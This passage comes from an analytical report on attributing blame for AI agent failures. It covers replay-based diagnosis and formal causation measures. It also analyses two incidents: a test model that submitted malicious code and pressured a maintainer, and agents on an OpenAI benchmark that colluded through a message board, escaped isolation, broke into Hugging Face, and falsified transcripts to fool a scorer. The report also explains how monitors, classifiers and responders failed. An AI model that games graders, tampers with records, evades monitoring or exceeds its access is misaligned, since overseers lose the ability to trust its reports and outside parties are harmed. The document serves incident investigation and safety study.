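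In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) do this for an agent's own steps. For each step of a failed run, they have a language model propose three small corrections, then substitute each in turn and work out the rest of the run. The step scores 1 if any correction turns failure into success, and 0 otherwise. A step that scores 1 in effect passes the but-for test, with later steps allowed to change in response to the correction. Across four sets of problems, they repaired 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%), with rates ranging from 52.4% for school mathematics to 21.9% for difficult questions that needed web searches.

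The repairs in the two sets that involved browsing are less certain, because a language model predicted the result and nobody reran the agent. When Bonagiri and colleagues checked a sample by hand, about 91% of the claimed repairs in one set and 86% in the other were genuine. The model that proposed the corrections also saw the right answer to each problem, and withholding it lowered results on the difficult web questions by 21 percentage points. A score of 0 is weak evidence, because a fourth proposal might have worked.

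*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the result of a replay to improve the diagnosis. The method picks a suspect step, patches it according to the diagnosis and reruns the agent. If the new run succeeds, the method compares the two runs before deciding which step to blame. It located errors more accurately than other methods using the same underlying model on all four benchmarks tested. The rerun guards against a plausible but wrong first diagnosis, but patching a late step can also succeed by making up for an earlier mistake. *AgenTracer* (2025) labels over 2,000 failed runs by substituting correct actions, then uses them to train a small model to identify the decisive step from the log alone.

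A corrected run may also succeed by luck. Canale and Soulis (2026) control for this with a placebo in *ReplayRCA*. They restore a simulated shop's back office to its state before the chosen step, substitute the action a diagnosing model recommends, and let the original agent finish the task five times. For the placebo, they do the same with the agent's original action, then subtract its success rate from that of the corrected runs. The control is necessary because reruns from a random step with nothing corrected succeeded 27.7% of the time.

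On 62 failures, Grok 4.7 did best of 13 recent models, raising the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo, but no difference between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In one task, an agent handling compensation for late deliveries failed because of its email to the customer. Nine models rewrote the email. The agent succeeded in all five reruns with seven of the rewrites and in four of five with the other two, compared with one in five with its own email. Another model instead changed a refund one step earlier. The agent then failed all five reruns, although it succeeded in three of five without any change.

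Canale and Soulis also had some of the models supervise the same runs live, with one chance to intervene. GPT-6.1 Sol gained 45.2 points when it diagnosed failures afterwards but only 30.6 as a supervisor. It tended to step in early and make the agent read something, so the agent could still repeat its mistake later. A company therefore can't assume that a model good at explaining incidents will be a good monitor.

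### What a log can show without a replay

Replays take a lot of computing, so many developers instead use a language model to identify the faulty step from the log. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for this, Who&When, built from 184 failures of systems in which several AI agents work together. The paper defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. Experts identified this error by reading the logs and discussing doubtful cases. The best methods at the time identified the right agent in 53.5% of failures but the right step in only 14.2%.

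Scores have risen since then. *RAFFLES* (Zhu, Hong and colleagues, 2025) reached about 52% on one half of the dataset and 28% on the other. *ReCast* (2026) reports that a newer GPT model that read the logs step by step scored between 16% and 32% across Who&When and a later benchmark.

Such scores are hard to interpret. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step, without reading anything, was right 67% to 96% of the time on the data they examined. They also replayed 596 failed runs of agents serving airline and retail customers to find an action after which the agent could no longer reach its goal. Only 66 (11.1%) contained one. In the others, the agent stopped while success was still possible, and by convention the label marks the point where it gave up. On the 66 confirmed cases, naming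 the last step did little better than chance. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) similarly reports that predictors that never check one step against another can match or beat GPT-4.1 on existing benchmarks.

The deeper problem is that many failures have no single correct attribution. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) reports a study in which three experts independently examined 289 runs and marked every step they thought contributed to failure. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts agreed on 16.2%, two agreed on 27.8%, and only one marked the remaining 56.1%. In the paper's example, one analyst faults an agent for not searching the web first, while another thinks starting with code was acceptable.

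They conclude that models looked bad at attribution because earlier benchmarks allowed only one answer. They scored each model on how well it reproduced the experts' ranking of steps, where 1 is a perfect match. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 0.79 on the shorter logs and 0.44 on the longer ones, while random rankings got 0.31 and 0.13.

We should expect some of this disagreement, given the definitions of cause. If three layers all failed, each failure is a but-for cause, and the rule of picking the earliest is only a convention. The analysts who disagree about web searches are applying different norms, like a company and its critics arguing over whether a classifier should have been on. A replay cannot show which plan was proper, but it can show whether following a given plan would have led to success, so some attributions are still wrong even when several are right.

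### Faults outside the agent

All of these replay methods change what the agent did, so they cannot test causes that lie in the systems around it. *CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) measures the consequences in a simulation of payment problems. In a typical case, an agent checks whether a customer's payment has settled, sees it listed as unsettled, waits, checks again and closes the case. The payment had settled four minutes earlier, but the message reporting it was lost, so the customer never receives the goods they paid for.

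In the simulation, four financial systems receive messages that may arrive late, twice, out of order or not at all. Sharma can rerun any episode with a particular message repaired and everything else unchanged. This gives an exact split of the loss L:

L(π, w) = [L(π, w) − L(π, w₀)] + [L(π, w₀) − L(π\*, w₀)] + L(π\*, w₀)

π is the agent's decision rule, π\* is the best rule that uses no privileged information, w is what happened, and w₀ is the same case with every message repaired. The first bracket is the effect of the infrastructure, and the second is the effect of using π instead of π\*. The last term is the loss that would have occurred under π\* anyway. The parts always add up to the loss, but individual parts can be negative. One rule, which shipped goods at the first sign of payment, did slightly better with faults than without them because a lost message sometimes prevented a shipment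 it should not have made.

To test attribution methods against known answers, Sharma took cases that the agent solved and planted faults in them. The 545 episodes fall into four groups:

- In 169, a single fault caused the loss.
- In 126, two faults caused it together and neither would have done so alone.
- In 70, there were two faults and either was enough.
- In 180, the agent's own decisions caused the loss.

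Every episode also contained harmless faults. In an earlier version without them, simply naming the first fault was always right.

| Method | One fault | Both needed | Either enough | Agent at fault | Replays per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blame the last irreversible action | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.0 |
| Blame the first late or missing message | 7% | 13% | 53% | 0% | 1.0 |
| Change only the agent's steps | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70.5 |
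| Repair one fault at a time | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 8.4 |
| Find a minimal repair set | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.3 |
| Joint Shapley | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 280.1 |

The agent-only method was certain to score 0% in the first three groups, as Sharma points out, because its model contains no variable for a message. The experiment also shows the cost of this omission. The method attributed every infrastructure failure to the agent, along with $114,383.40 of losses that the agent did not cause. Acting on its findings would have recovered none of that money. An inquiry would make the same error if its model had variables for the agent's decisions but none for the monitor or the pager.

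When either of two faults was enough to cause a failure, repairing one fault at a time identifies neither, for the same reason that neither the monitor nor the responder counts as a cause under the but-for test. In Sharma's test of repairs, repairing one fault at a time recovered 82.4% of the infrastructure losses, and minimal repair sets recovered all of them.

In one episode, the company lost $28.00 on an order worth $24.99 after the processor's settlement message disappeared and a bank message arrived out of order. Repairing either fault would have prevented the loss. Joint Shapley, which first uses the exact split to separate the agent from the infrastructure, assigns $14.00 to each of these two faults and nothing to the other five faults present. Under the agent-only method, by contrast, the agent should have shipped the goods at the start, when it had no evidence of payment.

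Finding the minimal repair sets took so few replays because no set contained more than two messages. Joint Shapley needed about 120 times as many, but it also divides the loss among the faults. A company needs that division if it has to split the cost, but not if it only wants to know what to fix.

These results come from a narrow set of tests. The agents were deterministic programs, not language models, so a single replay gave an exact answer. All the episodes took place in one simulated environment, where a fault could do harm only by changing what the agent saw. The agent-only method is a simplified stand-in with seven alternative actions to choose from, and its score doesn't show how well Shah's software or CausalFlow would perform. Overdetermination occurred in only 5.6% of episodes with infrastructure losses, but it may be more common among safeguards, since a neglected layer tends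 to have several defects.

### What randomness does to "would have happened"

If the agent is a language model rather than one of Sharma's programs, the question "would the file have leaked if the filter had worked?" may have no yes-or-no answer, because the agent might try the upload route in 6 reruns out of 10. One way to make the question precise is to let the agent make all its later choices afresh and report how often harm occurs. The other is to reuse the random numbers behind its original choices, so that only the intervention can change what follows.

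Mahale uses a chain of four steps to show how much depends on this choice. The first and third are irrelevant. The second retrieves a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, and the fourth copies that value 9 times in 10 and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of the second and fourth steps. On the recorded run both were 1, so the outcome was 1. The table gives the average change in the outcome when the investigator redraws each step.

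| Step redrawn | Fresh randomness afterwards | Original random numbers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| First (irrelevant) | −0.50 | 0 |
| Second (retrieves the value) | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Third (irrelevant) | −0.05 | 0 |
| Fourth (copies the value) | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With fresh randomness, the irrelevant first step has exactly the same effect as the retrieval, and Mahale proves that this holds on every run of the chain. Reusing the original random numbers separates the two steps and also changes which step gets the blame. Shah's rule put the blame on the fourth step in all 60 trials, whereas the second step had the largest effect in 52 of them when the original random numbers were reused. Mahale considers both answers defensible, because the outcome became inevitable at the fourth step but the choice at the second step made the difference. Reusing the random numbers seems better suited to actual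 causation, which concerns a particular run rather than runs of that kind.

But a step with a measured effect of zero may still have contributed to the outcome. The fourth step reverses the retrieved value about one time in ten. When it does, the outcome is 0.5 whether the retrieval returns 0 or 1, so redrawing the retrieval has no effect, even though it contributes half of the outcome directly. The investigator can reveal this dependence by holding the fourth step at its actual value, as the 2015 version of the Halpern-Pearl test allows.

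Reusing randomness is difficult in practice. Setting a model's temperature to zero, which makes it always choose the most likely next token (a word or part of a word), does not guarantee repeatable output. Mahale cites an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 such runs from the same prompt produced 80 different texts. The texts were identical for the first 102 tokens and then diverged, because the arithmetic inside the model varied slightly with the load on the server. Special software removed the variation, but a company that uses a model on someone else's servers may not be able to install it.

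The environment must be restored just as carefully. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved snapshots of 24 moments in a simulated task where tools sometimes failed at random. They restored each snapshot five times and continued with a fixed program in place of a language model. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run for 9 of the 24 snapshots when tools failed 5% of the time, and for 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Once they saved and restored that position, every copy matched the original.

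An investigator who had only compared the copies with one another would have trusted a faulty replay. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want every attribution to include a measured rate of agreement between the original run and an unedited replay. None of the replay systems they surveyed, including Shah's, CausalFlow and REFLECT, reports this rate. The practical harm from faulty replays is unknown, because in their own experiment the final results matched even where the steps differed.

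### How much computation the definitions need

After rerunning an agent, an investigator still has to search the results for causes. Computer scientists have worked out how hard this search can get under each version of the Halpern-Pearl definition. They measure the difficulty against NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly but may take very long to find.

- Under the 2001 version, deciding whether an event is a cause is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, as Eiter and Lukasiewicz proved. One has to find a contingency and then confirm that the sufficiency clause holds for every subset of the remaining variables. If every variable has only two values, the problem is NP-complete.
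- Under the 2005 version it is D₂ᴾ-complete, by a result of Aleksandrowicz, Chockler, Halpern and Ivrii. A cause can now contain several variables, so one also has to show that no smaller set passes the same test.
- Under the 2015 version it is Dᴾ-complete, as Halpern showed. Without the sufficiency clause, one only has to find a suitable set of variables to hold fixed and show that no smaller cause exists.

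The 2015 version is therefore the easiest in the worst case. Even so, Ibrahim and colleagues note that just checking a proposed cause is "beyond NP", which has held back practical use. Worst cases are rare among models that people draw by hand. *From Checking to Inference* translates the 2015 test into a form that general-purpose optimisation software can solve. On models with more than 8,000 binary variables, checking a suspected cause took seconds and finding a cause without a suspect took minutes. A realistic diagram of a company's safeguards is unlikely to be that large.

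Exact Shapley values are harder to compute. In general the problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, when even finding one may be difficult. Sampling avoids the exact calculation but is less precise. Sharma calculated exact values for up to 12 faults and sampled above that, and the sampled values came within 1.88% of the exact ones.

When each entry in the calculation requires a rerun, the number of reruns becomes the main constraint. With 12 possible faults, testing each repair alone and each pair takes at most 78 settings, while the exact Shapley value may need all 4,096 combinations. If each setting must be rerun 50 times because the agent behaves randomly, the totals are 3,900 and 204,800 reruns. An investigator who can do only a limited number of reruns should look for small repair sets first.

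### Replaying a real incident

In a test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The model had internet access, and its safeguards against hacking were off. The institute says no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the institute replayed the scenario with changes to see what had led the model to attack.

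When the institute told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the rate of attacks did not fall. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. So the model does not seem to have attacked because it mistook the target for part of the exercise, and a clearer briefing would probably not have prevented the attack. The original log could not have shown this, because it records only what the model did with the briefing it had.

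The institute also ran the scenario with newer Claude models, which is Shah's intervention of switching models. They attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. The lower rate may mean that the newer models are less inclined to attack real people, or that they recognised the replay as a test. An unedited replay with the original model can show whether the reconstruction reproduces the original behaviour, but not how a newer model would act if it believed the situation was real.

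## The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident as a worked case

Outside investigators could not replay the July 2026 incident in this way. OpenAI (2026) said in an update to its first public account that it had deactivated and encrypted the model mainly responsible and restricted researchers' access to it. Claims about what would have prevented the break-in therefore rest on logs, on tests OpenAI ran afterwards, and on how its staff handled other alerts.

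### What happened

On 7 July, OpenAI resumed testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an AI agent must attack a program through a particular flaw. The company launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own isolated environment. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through a shared internal service.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) attribute about 95% of the agents involved to a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5% to the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

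Many of the tasks were impossible to solve as intended. The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. Agents stuck on such tasks found that they could leave messages for other agents through the software service. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

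By then the agents could produce correct answers without solving the tasks. But they believed a scorer would also check how they had got each answer, and Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

The agents reached the internet on 8 July and Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. They ran commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories before Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by AI agents without identifying the model behind them. OpenAI discovered its agents' activity on 19 July, after an alert about its own systems, and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

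### The failures OpenAI names

OpenAI names five failures: training that reinforced the behaviour, production safeguards it did not apply, monitors it did not run, isolation that failed, and early warnings that should have led to a faster response. It also estimates what would have happened if it had applied the safeguards or run the monitors.

In training, some agents that could not complete a task as intended probed the systems around them, found a shortcut and received a reward for it. OpenAI found that this probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model, and says that reinforcing it "may have contributed" to the incident. That caution is justified because OpenAI reports no test of the same model trained without those rewards. This tendency also varied between agents, as over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board quickly joined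 the attack, but a few refused because they considered it unethical.

OpenAI left its production safeguards off to measure how well the models could hack. These safeguards include classifiers that block hacking, a second model that reviews risky actions, the system prompt (a model's standing instructions in a product) and the harness (the software around the model). After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. It reports that with the production ChatGPT harness and system prompt, "the propensity to compromise infrastructure can drop over 100x".

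This evidence is weaker than it looks. Elsewhere in its technical report, OpenAI reports a similar drop in "preliminary experiments" and attributes it to the harness for Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI does not name the model tested, and it had stopped running the research model by 25 July, so the figure may come from a different model.

Making each agent less likely to attack also may not reduce the probability of an incident by the same factor. If 700 agents would have attacked and each became 100 times less likely to, we would still expect about seven attackers. Seven might have been enough, since one agent found the working credentials and another was the first to run commands on Hugging Face's servers. But most agents joined after others had made progress, so with fewer willing to start, the attack might never have grown.

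The classifiers are a stronger reason to think that production safeguards would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI says they would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues did not assess the question, but they think the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the actions in the attack. But a classifier that blocks hacking also blocks a test of hacking, so this is close to saying that OpenAI could have prevented the break-in by not running the test.

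The missing monitors read a model's chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI already applied them to many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not to these tests. OpenAI says its "currently deployed CoT monitoring system" would have "paged our security team more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems" if it had been running.

"Currently deployed" means deployed in late August, after the incident, so the claim is not about the monitor OpenAI could have switched on in July. OpenAI also says it used hindsight to improve its monitor's ability to catch this kind of behaviour when it reviewed past runs. If the deployed monitor includes those improvements, a test on the same incident will overstate how well it would have done without them. An older monitor might still have raised an alarm, perhaps later.

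Paging staff also does not by itself stop a run. OpenAI introduced its 30-minute rule for severe alerts after the incident. Even under the new system, paged staff "have the option" to end experiments, according to the technical report, and OpenAI is still building a way to stop runs automatically when nobody answers.

OpenAI had tested the isolated environment, but the software service had flaws that were unknown at the time. Engineers repaired the service on 5 and 6 July, but the repairs kept the agents off the internet only until 8 July. "The isolation worked" therefore has to mean that the agents had no usable route to the internet at all.

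The early warnings began in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On-call staff let the run continue after the alert on 27 June.

### A model with five variables

The following model is this report's own simplification, and neither OpenAI nor the outside investigators use it. Let H be 1 if the agents break into Hugging Face:

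H = D AND P AND S AND (C OR R).

- D: the agents had a disposition to break rules in order to pass their tests.
- P: the production safeguards were missing.
- S: the isolation failed.
- C: the chain-of-thought monitor was not running.
- R: the responders would have let the run continue if the monitor had paged them.

The early warnings have no variable of their own because they serve here mainly as evidence about R. They may also have affected the outcome through D. The research model trained while agents had the earlier message board and internet access, so a firm response in May might have changed what it learned.

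In the actual case D, P, S and C are all 1, but R is uncertain. If the responders would have stopped the run, so that R = 0, the break-in required all four of the other failures. Each is then a but-for cause with a degree of responsibility of 1. Each has a Shapley share of 1/4 because it completes the harm in a quarter of the possible orders.

If the responders would have let the run continue, the monitoring layer has two defects, and either is enough to disable it. Repairing D, P or S alone would still have prevented the break-in, but repairing the monitoring layer would have required changing both C and R. On the 2015 version of the Halpern-Pearl definition, the causes are {D}, {P}, {S} and {C, R}. To calculate the Shapley shares, we write H as DPSC + DPSR − DPSCR. D, P and S each get 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/5 = 3/10, and C and R each get 1/4 − 1/5 = 1/20.

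| Failure | Responsibility if R = 0 | Share if R = 0 | Responsibility if R = 1 | Share if R = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition (D) | 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 3/10 |
| Missing production safeguards (P) | 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 3/10 |
| Failed isolation (S) | 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 3/10 |
| Missing monitor (C) | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/20 |
| Responders (R) | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/20 |

As in the leak, a second defect lowers the monitoring layer's total share, here from 1/4 to 1/10.

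The table also assumes that the production safeguards would certainly have prevented the break-in. Suppose instead that R = 0 and that the agents would still have succeeded with probability q if those safeguards had been on. P's share is then (1 − q)/4, and each of the other three failures gets (1 − q)/4 + q/3. If we read OpenAI's figure as q = 0.01, all four shares stay close to 1/4. If seven willing agents would have had an even chance of success, then q = 0.5, and P's share falls to 1/8 while the others rise to 7/24 each.

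Adding the order of events changes the verdict on the monitoring layer, as it did for the alarm that never sounded. Let A be 1 if responders actually received the monitor's page and let the run continue:

- A = (NOT C) AND R
- H = D AND P AND S AND (C OR A)

No monitor was running, so there was no page to respond to and A was 0. The missing monitor is then the only cause within its layer, whatever the value of R, but the Shapley shares stay the same.

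### Would the responders have stopped the run?

The best available evidence about R is what OpenAI's staff did after three real alerts.

| Alert | What responders found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | ExploitGym agents were using a message board and moving through the network | Staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Someone had gained administrator access to the software service | Staff took the service offline and revoked credentials; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
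| 19 July | Unusual activity involving internal credentials came from ExploitGym agents | Staff began stopping the runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert |

The 27 June alert is the closest match to the page a monitor might have sent in July. Responders learned about the message board and still let the run continue. The first confirmed disclosure of data from a Hugging Face server came at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, so a page sent more than a day earlier would have arrived before 04:38 on 10 July. A page sent before the morning of 9 July could have reported little beyond more messages and more internet access. That morning, agents broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company, and a page about that break-in should have been much harder to dismiss.

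The 19 July response suggests the opposite. Staff stopped the runs, and their delay of five and a half hours would have been short enough if the page had come a day before the breach. But by 19 July agents were deep inside OpenAI's own systems, and they gained further access while staff were investigating. After the 5 July alert, staff interrupted the agents but allowed testing to resume before closing every route out. A similar pause on 9 July might only have postponed the break-in. R is therefore not really a yes-or-no variable, and R = 0 has to mean a stop that lasted.

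On this record, the responders would probably have let the run continue if the page described only messages and internet access, and would more likely have stopped it if the page described a break-in at another company. To settle the matter, an investigator would need to know what the page would have said, which OpenAI could find out by running the July version of its monitor over the recorded agents in order and noting the time, severity and wording of the first alert.

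The investigator would also need the on-call instructions in force that week, including who could stop a run and whether the 5 July incident had changed the rules. Records of the 27 June decision would show whether staff misunderstood the activity or understood it and accepted the risk. The company's monitors already covered other runs, so their history could show how often and how quickly staff stopped a run after a comparable page. Asking the responders now what they would have done is less useful, because they know the outcome.

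Some of these documents may become available. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI about the incident and that other state attorneys general have asked the company to preserve internal documents.

If the evidence remains inconclusive, an investigator can assign a probability r to R = 1 and average the shares. The monitor's expected share is then 1/4 − r/5. If r = 1/2, the monitor gets 0.15, the responders get 0.025, and D, P and S get 0.275 each. An investigator who follows the Blackstone principle would instead give each failure the lowest share consistent with the evidence. D, P and S would then get 1/4 each, the monitor 1/20 and the responders nothing, which leaves a fifth of the blame unassigned.

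### Altered transcripts and a restricted investigation

Most of what outsiders know about the agents' behaviour comes from transcripts, and some of the agents tampered with theirs. These agents developed ways to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another, because they wanted to convince the imagined scorer that they had solved their tasks properly. Wijk and colleagues found this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7%). Every case they found was a small and obvious test, but they point out that a more ambitious alteration could be undetectable by design.

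OpenAI, however, writes in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool use "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". This is hard to reconcile with 96 altered transcripts, unless those logs are separate from the transcripts, or OpenAI means that its logs accurately recorded the false output that the tools returned. An investigator should find out which explanation is correct before relying on either account.

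The tampering matters more for some parts of the analysis than for others. A monitor that reads reasoning could probably still have detected the attack, because the agents discussed their plans openly and a search for agents disguising their reasoning found none. OpenAI says that its reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested, but a reviewer that judges commands can be misled by a record of the wrong command. The break-in itself is the best-established fact, since Hugging Face reconstructed it from more than 17,000 recorded events and the two companies found that they were investigating the same stolen credentials.

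The records also have gaps. Most transcripts lack a little of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' computing environments sometimes reset. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system it ran on, so the agents could have edited it, though Wijk and colleagues think this unlikely. They also had to estimate when individual actions happened. In a test against known times, the median error was about 12 seconds and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was wrong by about nine hours. Errors of a few minutes hardly matter to a claim about a day's warning, but they could reverse the apparent order of two agents' discoveries.

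Wijk and colleagues made three two-day visits to OpenAI. They started the first visit with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. By the second they had about 285, which covered only around 30% of the relevant activity. They did not discover that agents had successfully falsified their records until the third visit, when they had nearly all the relevant transcripts. If OpenAI had not invited them back, their report would have missed one of its main findings.

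The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and one played down how deceptive an agent's behaviour had been. The investigators saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol was lying to them, but say they might not have detected lying.

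The investigation's scope limits what it can contribute to the causal model. OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from the published report. The agreed questions covered what the agents did and why, but not how well the safeguards worked, how training had produced the behaviour, or how well OpenAI investigated the incident. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit. They saw only one transcript from before the software service was rebuilt on 6 July, so they could say little about the activity behind the 27 June alert.

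Their work therefore provides independent evidence about D and the attack itself, but almost none about C or R. No independent party has checked the hundredfold drop or the day's warning. These gaps are relevant to the proposals for independent investigation discussed in the next section.

### Whether Hugging Face's weaknesses belong in the model

The agents got in through previously unknown flaws in how Hugging Face processed datasets, and they used credentials that its users had left exposed on the internet. They spread through its systems over a weekend. Hugging Face says it has since closed the flaws and improved its alerts, so that a serious one pages a responder "in minutes, any day of the week".

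Let V be 1 if Hugging Face's systems had flaws that the agents could exploit:

H = D AND P AND S AND V AND (C OR R).

V is now a but-for cause with a degree of responsibility of 1. If R = 0, V and the other four failures get 1/5 each. If R = 1, D, P, S and V get 7/30 each, and C and R get 1/30 each. Including V therefore moves 20% or about 23% of the blame from OpenAI to the company it harmed, although OpenAI's conduct has not changed.

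Software normally has unknown flaws, so a world in which Hugging Face had none is less normal than the actual one. Excluding V for that reason would mean excluding S too, because OpenAI's isolation also failed through unknown flaws in another company's software. V and S differ because OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with production safeguards off, and relied on the isolation to protect everyone else. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the test. It had ordinary duties to protect its users' data, but no reason to expect an attack from OpenAI's models in particular.

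V therefore belongs in a model for deciding what to repair. Hugging Face has to fix its flaws whoever attacks next, and faster alerts might have limited the damage even if they came too late to prevent the first breach. V belongs in a division of blame only if Hugging Face fell short of a standard that applied to it, such as reasonable security for a company of its kind, and the fact that the agents got in does not establish that it did.

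The answer also depends on how the investigator defines the harm. If H means breaking into any outside company's or customer's system, fixing Hugging Face's flaws would not have prevented it, because agents had already broken into the application on Modal on 9 July. V is then no longer a cause. The missing monitor might not be one either, because OpenAI's claim of more than a day's warning is about Hugging Face and does not establish that the alert would have come before the Modal break-in.

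## What accident investigators and courts need from a causal finding

Whether the model should include Hugging Face's own flaws depends on whether the aim is to decide what to repair or to divide the blame. Aviation separates these two aims. Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which sets the international standards for investigating air accidents, makes prevention the sole objective of an investigation. Courts can still decide who pays, but in separate proceedings.

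### Inquiries that exclude blame

The separation exists because pilots, controllers and mechanics know things that no flight recorder captures, and they are more likely to talk if their answers will not be used against them. Annex 13 therefore restricts the disclosure of witness statements and cockpit recordings. American law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages.

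Under Annex 13, investigators still name causes, along with contributing factors. A contributing factor is something whose absence would have made the accident less likely or its consequences less severe. The filter's failure clearly qualifies as one in the leak. The monitor's failure qualifies if we use the probabilities from before the leak, when the responder had a 9 in 10 chance of doing the job properly. But once we know that the pager was off, a working monitor would not have made the leak any less likely. An investigator who wants both defects in the report should therefore use the earlier probabilities.

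Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, moves further away from the idea of a chain of causes. Her method, CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), treats an accident as a failure of control. The analyst draws the whole control structure, from the equipment up to managers and regulators, and writes down what each part was responsible for. For each part that did not do its job, the analyst asks why its behaviour seemed reasonable at the time, what information was available and which beliefs were wrong. Finally, the analyst looks for flaws in the structure as a whole, such as poor communication or a slow drift in practice, and uses them to make recommendations.

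An analyst applying CAST to the leak would ask why the pager was off, why the responder's manager did not know, and whether anyone had ever sent a test alarm through the whole layer. The analyst would spend little time on whether the monitor or the responder was the cause. They might find that staff had begun switching off their pagers because of false alarms, or that the monitor's supplier assumed somebody would answer while the responder assumed the filter would catch anything serious. The formal measures can produce such findings only if a modeller has already thought of the variables. But CAST has no rule for working out which repairs would have prevented the leak, so an analyst could recommend a better monitor without noticing that it would have made no difference that night.

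Why-Because Analysis, which Peter Ladkin and colleagues at Bielefeld University developed in the 1990s, is much closer to the formal definitions. The analyst lists events and conditions and draws an arrow from one to another if the second would not have happened without the first. This but-for test is based on David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, and the analyst applies it to every link, not only to the accident. The analyst also checks whether the causes listed for an event were together enough to bring it about. If they were not, the graph is incomplete.

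Michael Höhl and Ladkin applied the method to a Lufthansa Airbus A320 that overran a wet runway in Warsaw in 1993. The braking systems engaged late because the sensors did not register that the aircraft was firmly on the ground. The aircraft hit an earth bank beyond the runway and caught fire, and two people died. The official findings on cause focused on the crew, the weather and the aircraft. Höhl and Ladkin's graph also included the earth bank, because the aircraft would not have hit it if nobody had built it there. An airport can remove a bank, so leaving it out of the causes hid a possible safety improvement.

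For the leak, the graph would have arrows from the filter's failure and the monitoring layer's failure, because the file would have stayed inside if either had worked. The layer would still have failed if only the monitor's defect or only the responder's had been absent, so neither defect gets an arrow. This leaves the layer's failure unexplained. The second test reveals this gap, and the 2015 version of the Halpern-Pearl definition fills it with the joint cause {M, R}.

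| Method | What it would report about the leak |
|---|---|
| Why-Because Analysis | The filter and the monitoring layer each failed, and the layer's failure needs more explanation |
| CAST | Nobody was responsible for checking that an alarm would lead to a response |
| Halpern-Pearl, 2015 version | The causes are {F} and {M, R} |
| Degree of responsibility | Filter 1, monitor 1/2, responder 1/2 |
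| Shapley value | Filter 2/3, monitor 1/6, responder 1/6 |

### Whether numbers get in the way of learning

Leveson considers blame an obstacle to safety because it directs attention to who failed instead of why. Assigning numerical shares could make this worse, since the shares depend on what each party reveals. Suppose that only the responder's team knows the pager was off. If the team keeps quiet, the investigator assumes that the responder would have acted, and assigns 1/2 of the blame each to the filter and the monitor. The company then repairs those two but leaves the pager off, so the next alarm also fails to reach the responder. If the team speaks up, its own share rises from 0 to 1/6, the filter's rises to 2/3, and the monitor's falls to 1/6. Only the monitor's supplier benefits from the disclosure, and it may have no way of finding out about the pager.

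Somebody still has to bear the cost of the leak. If nobody divides it openly, it stays with the customers or falls on whichever party has the weakest contract. Air accidents also lead to lawsuits, which Annex 13 does not prevent. An inquiry can avoid assigning blame partly because another institution handles compensation.

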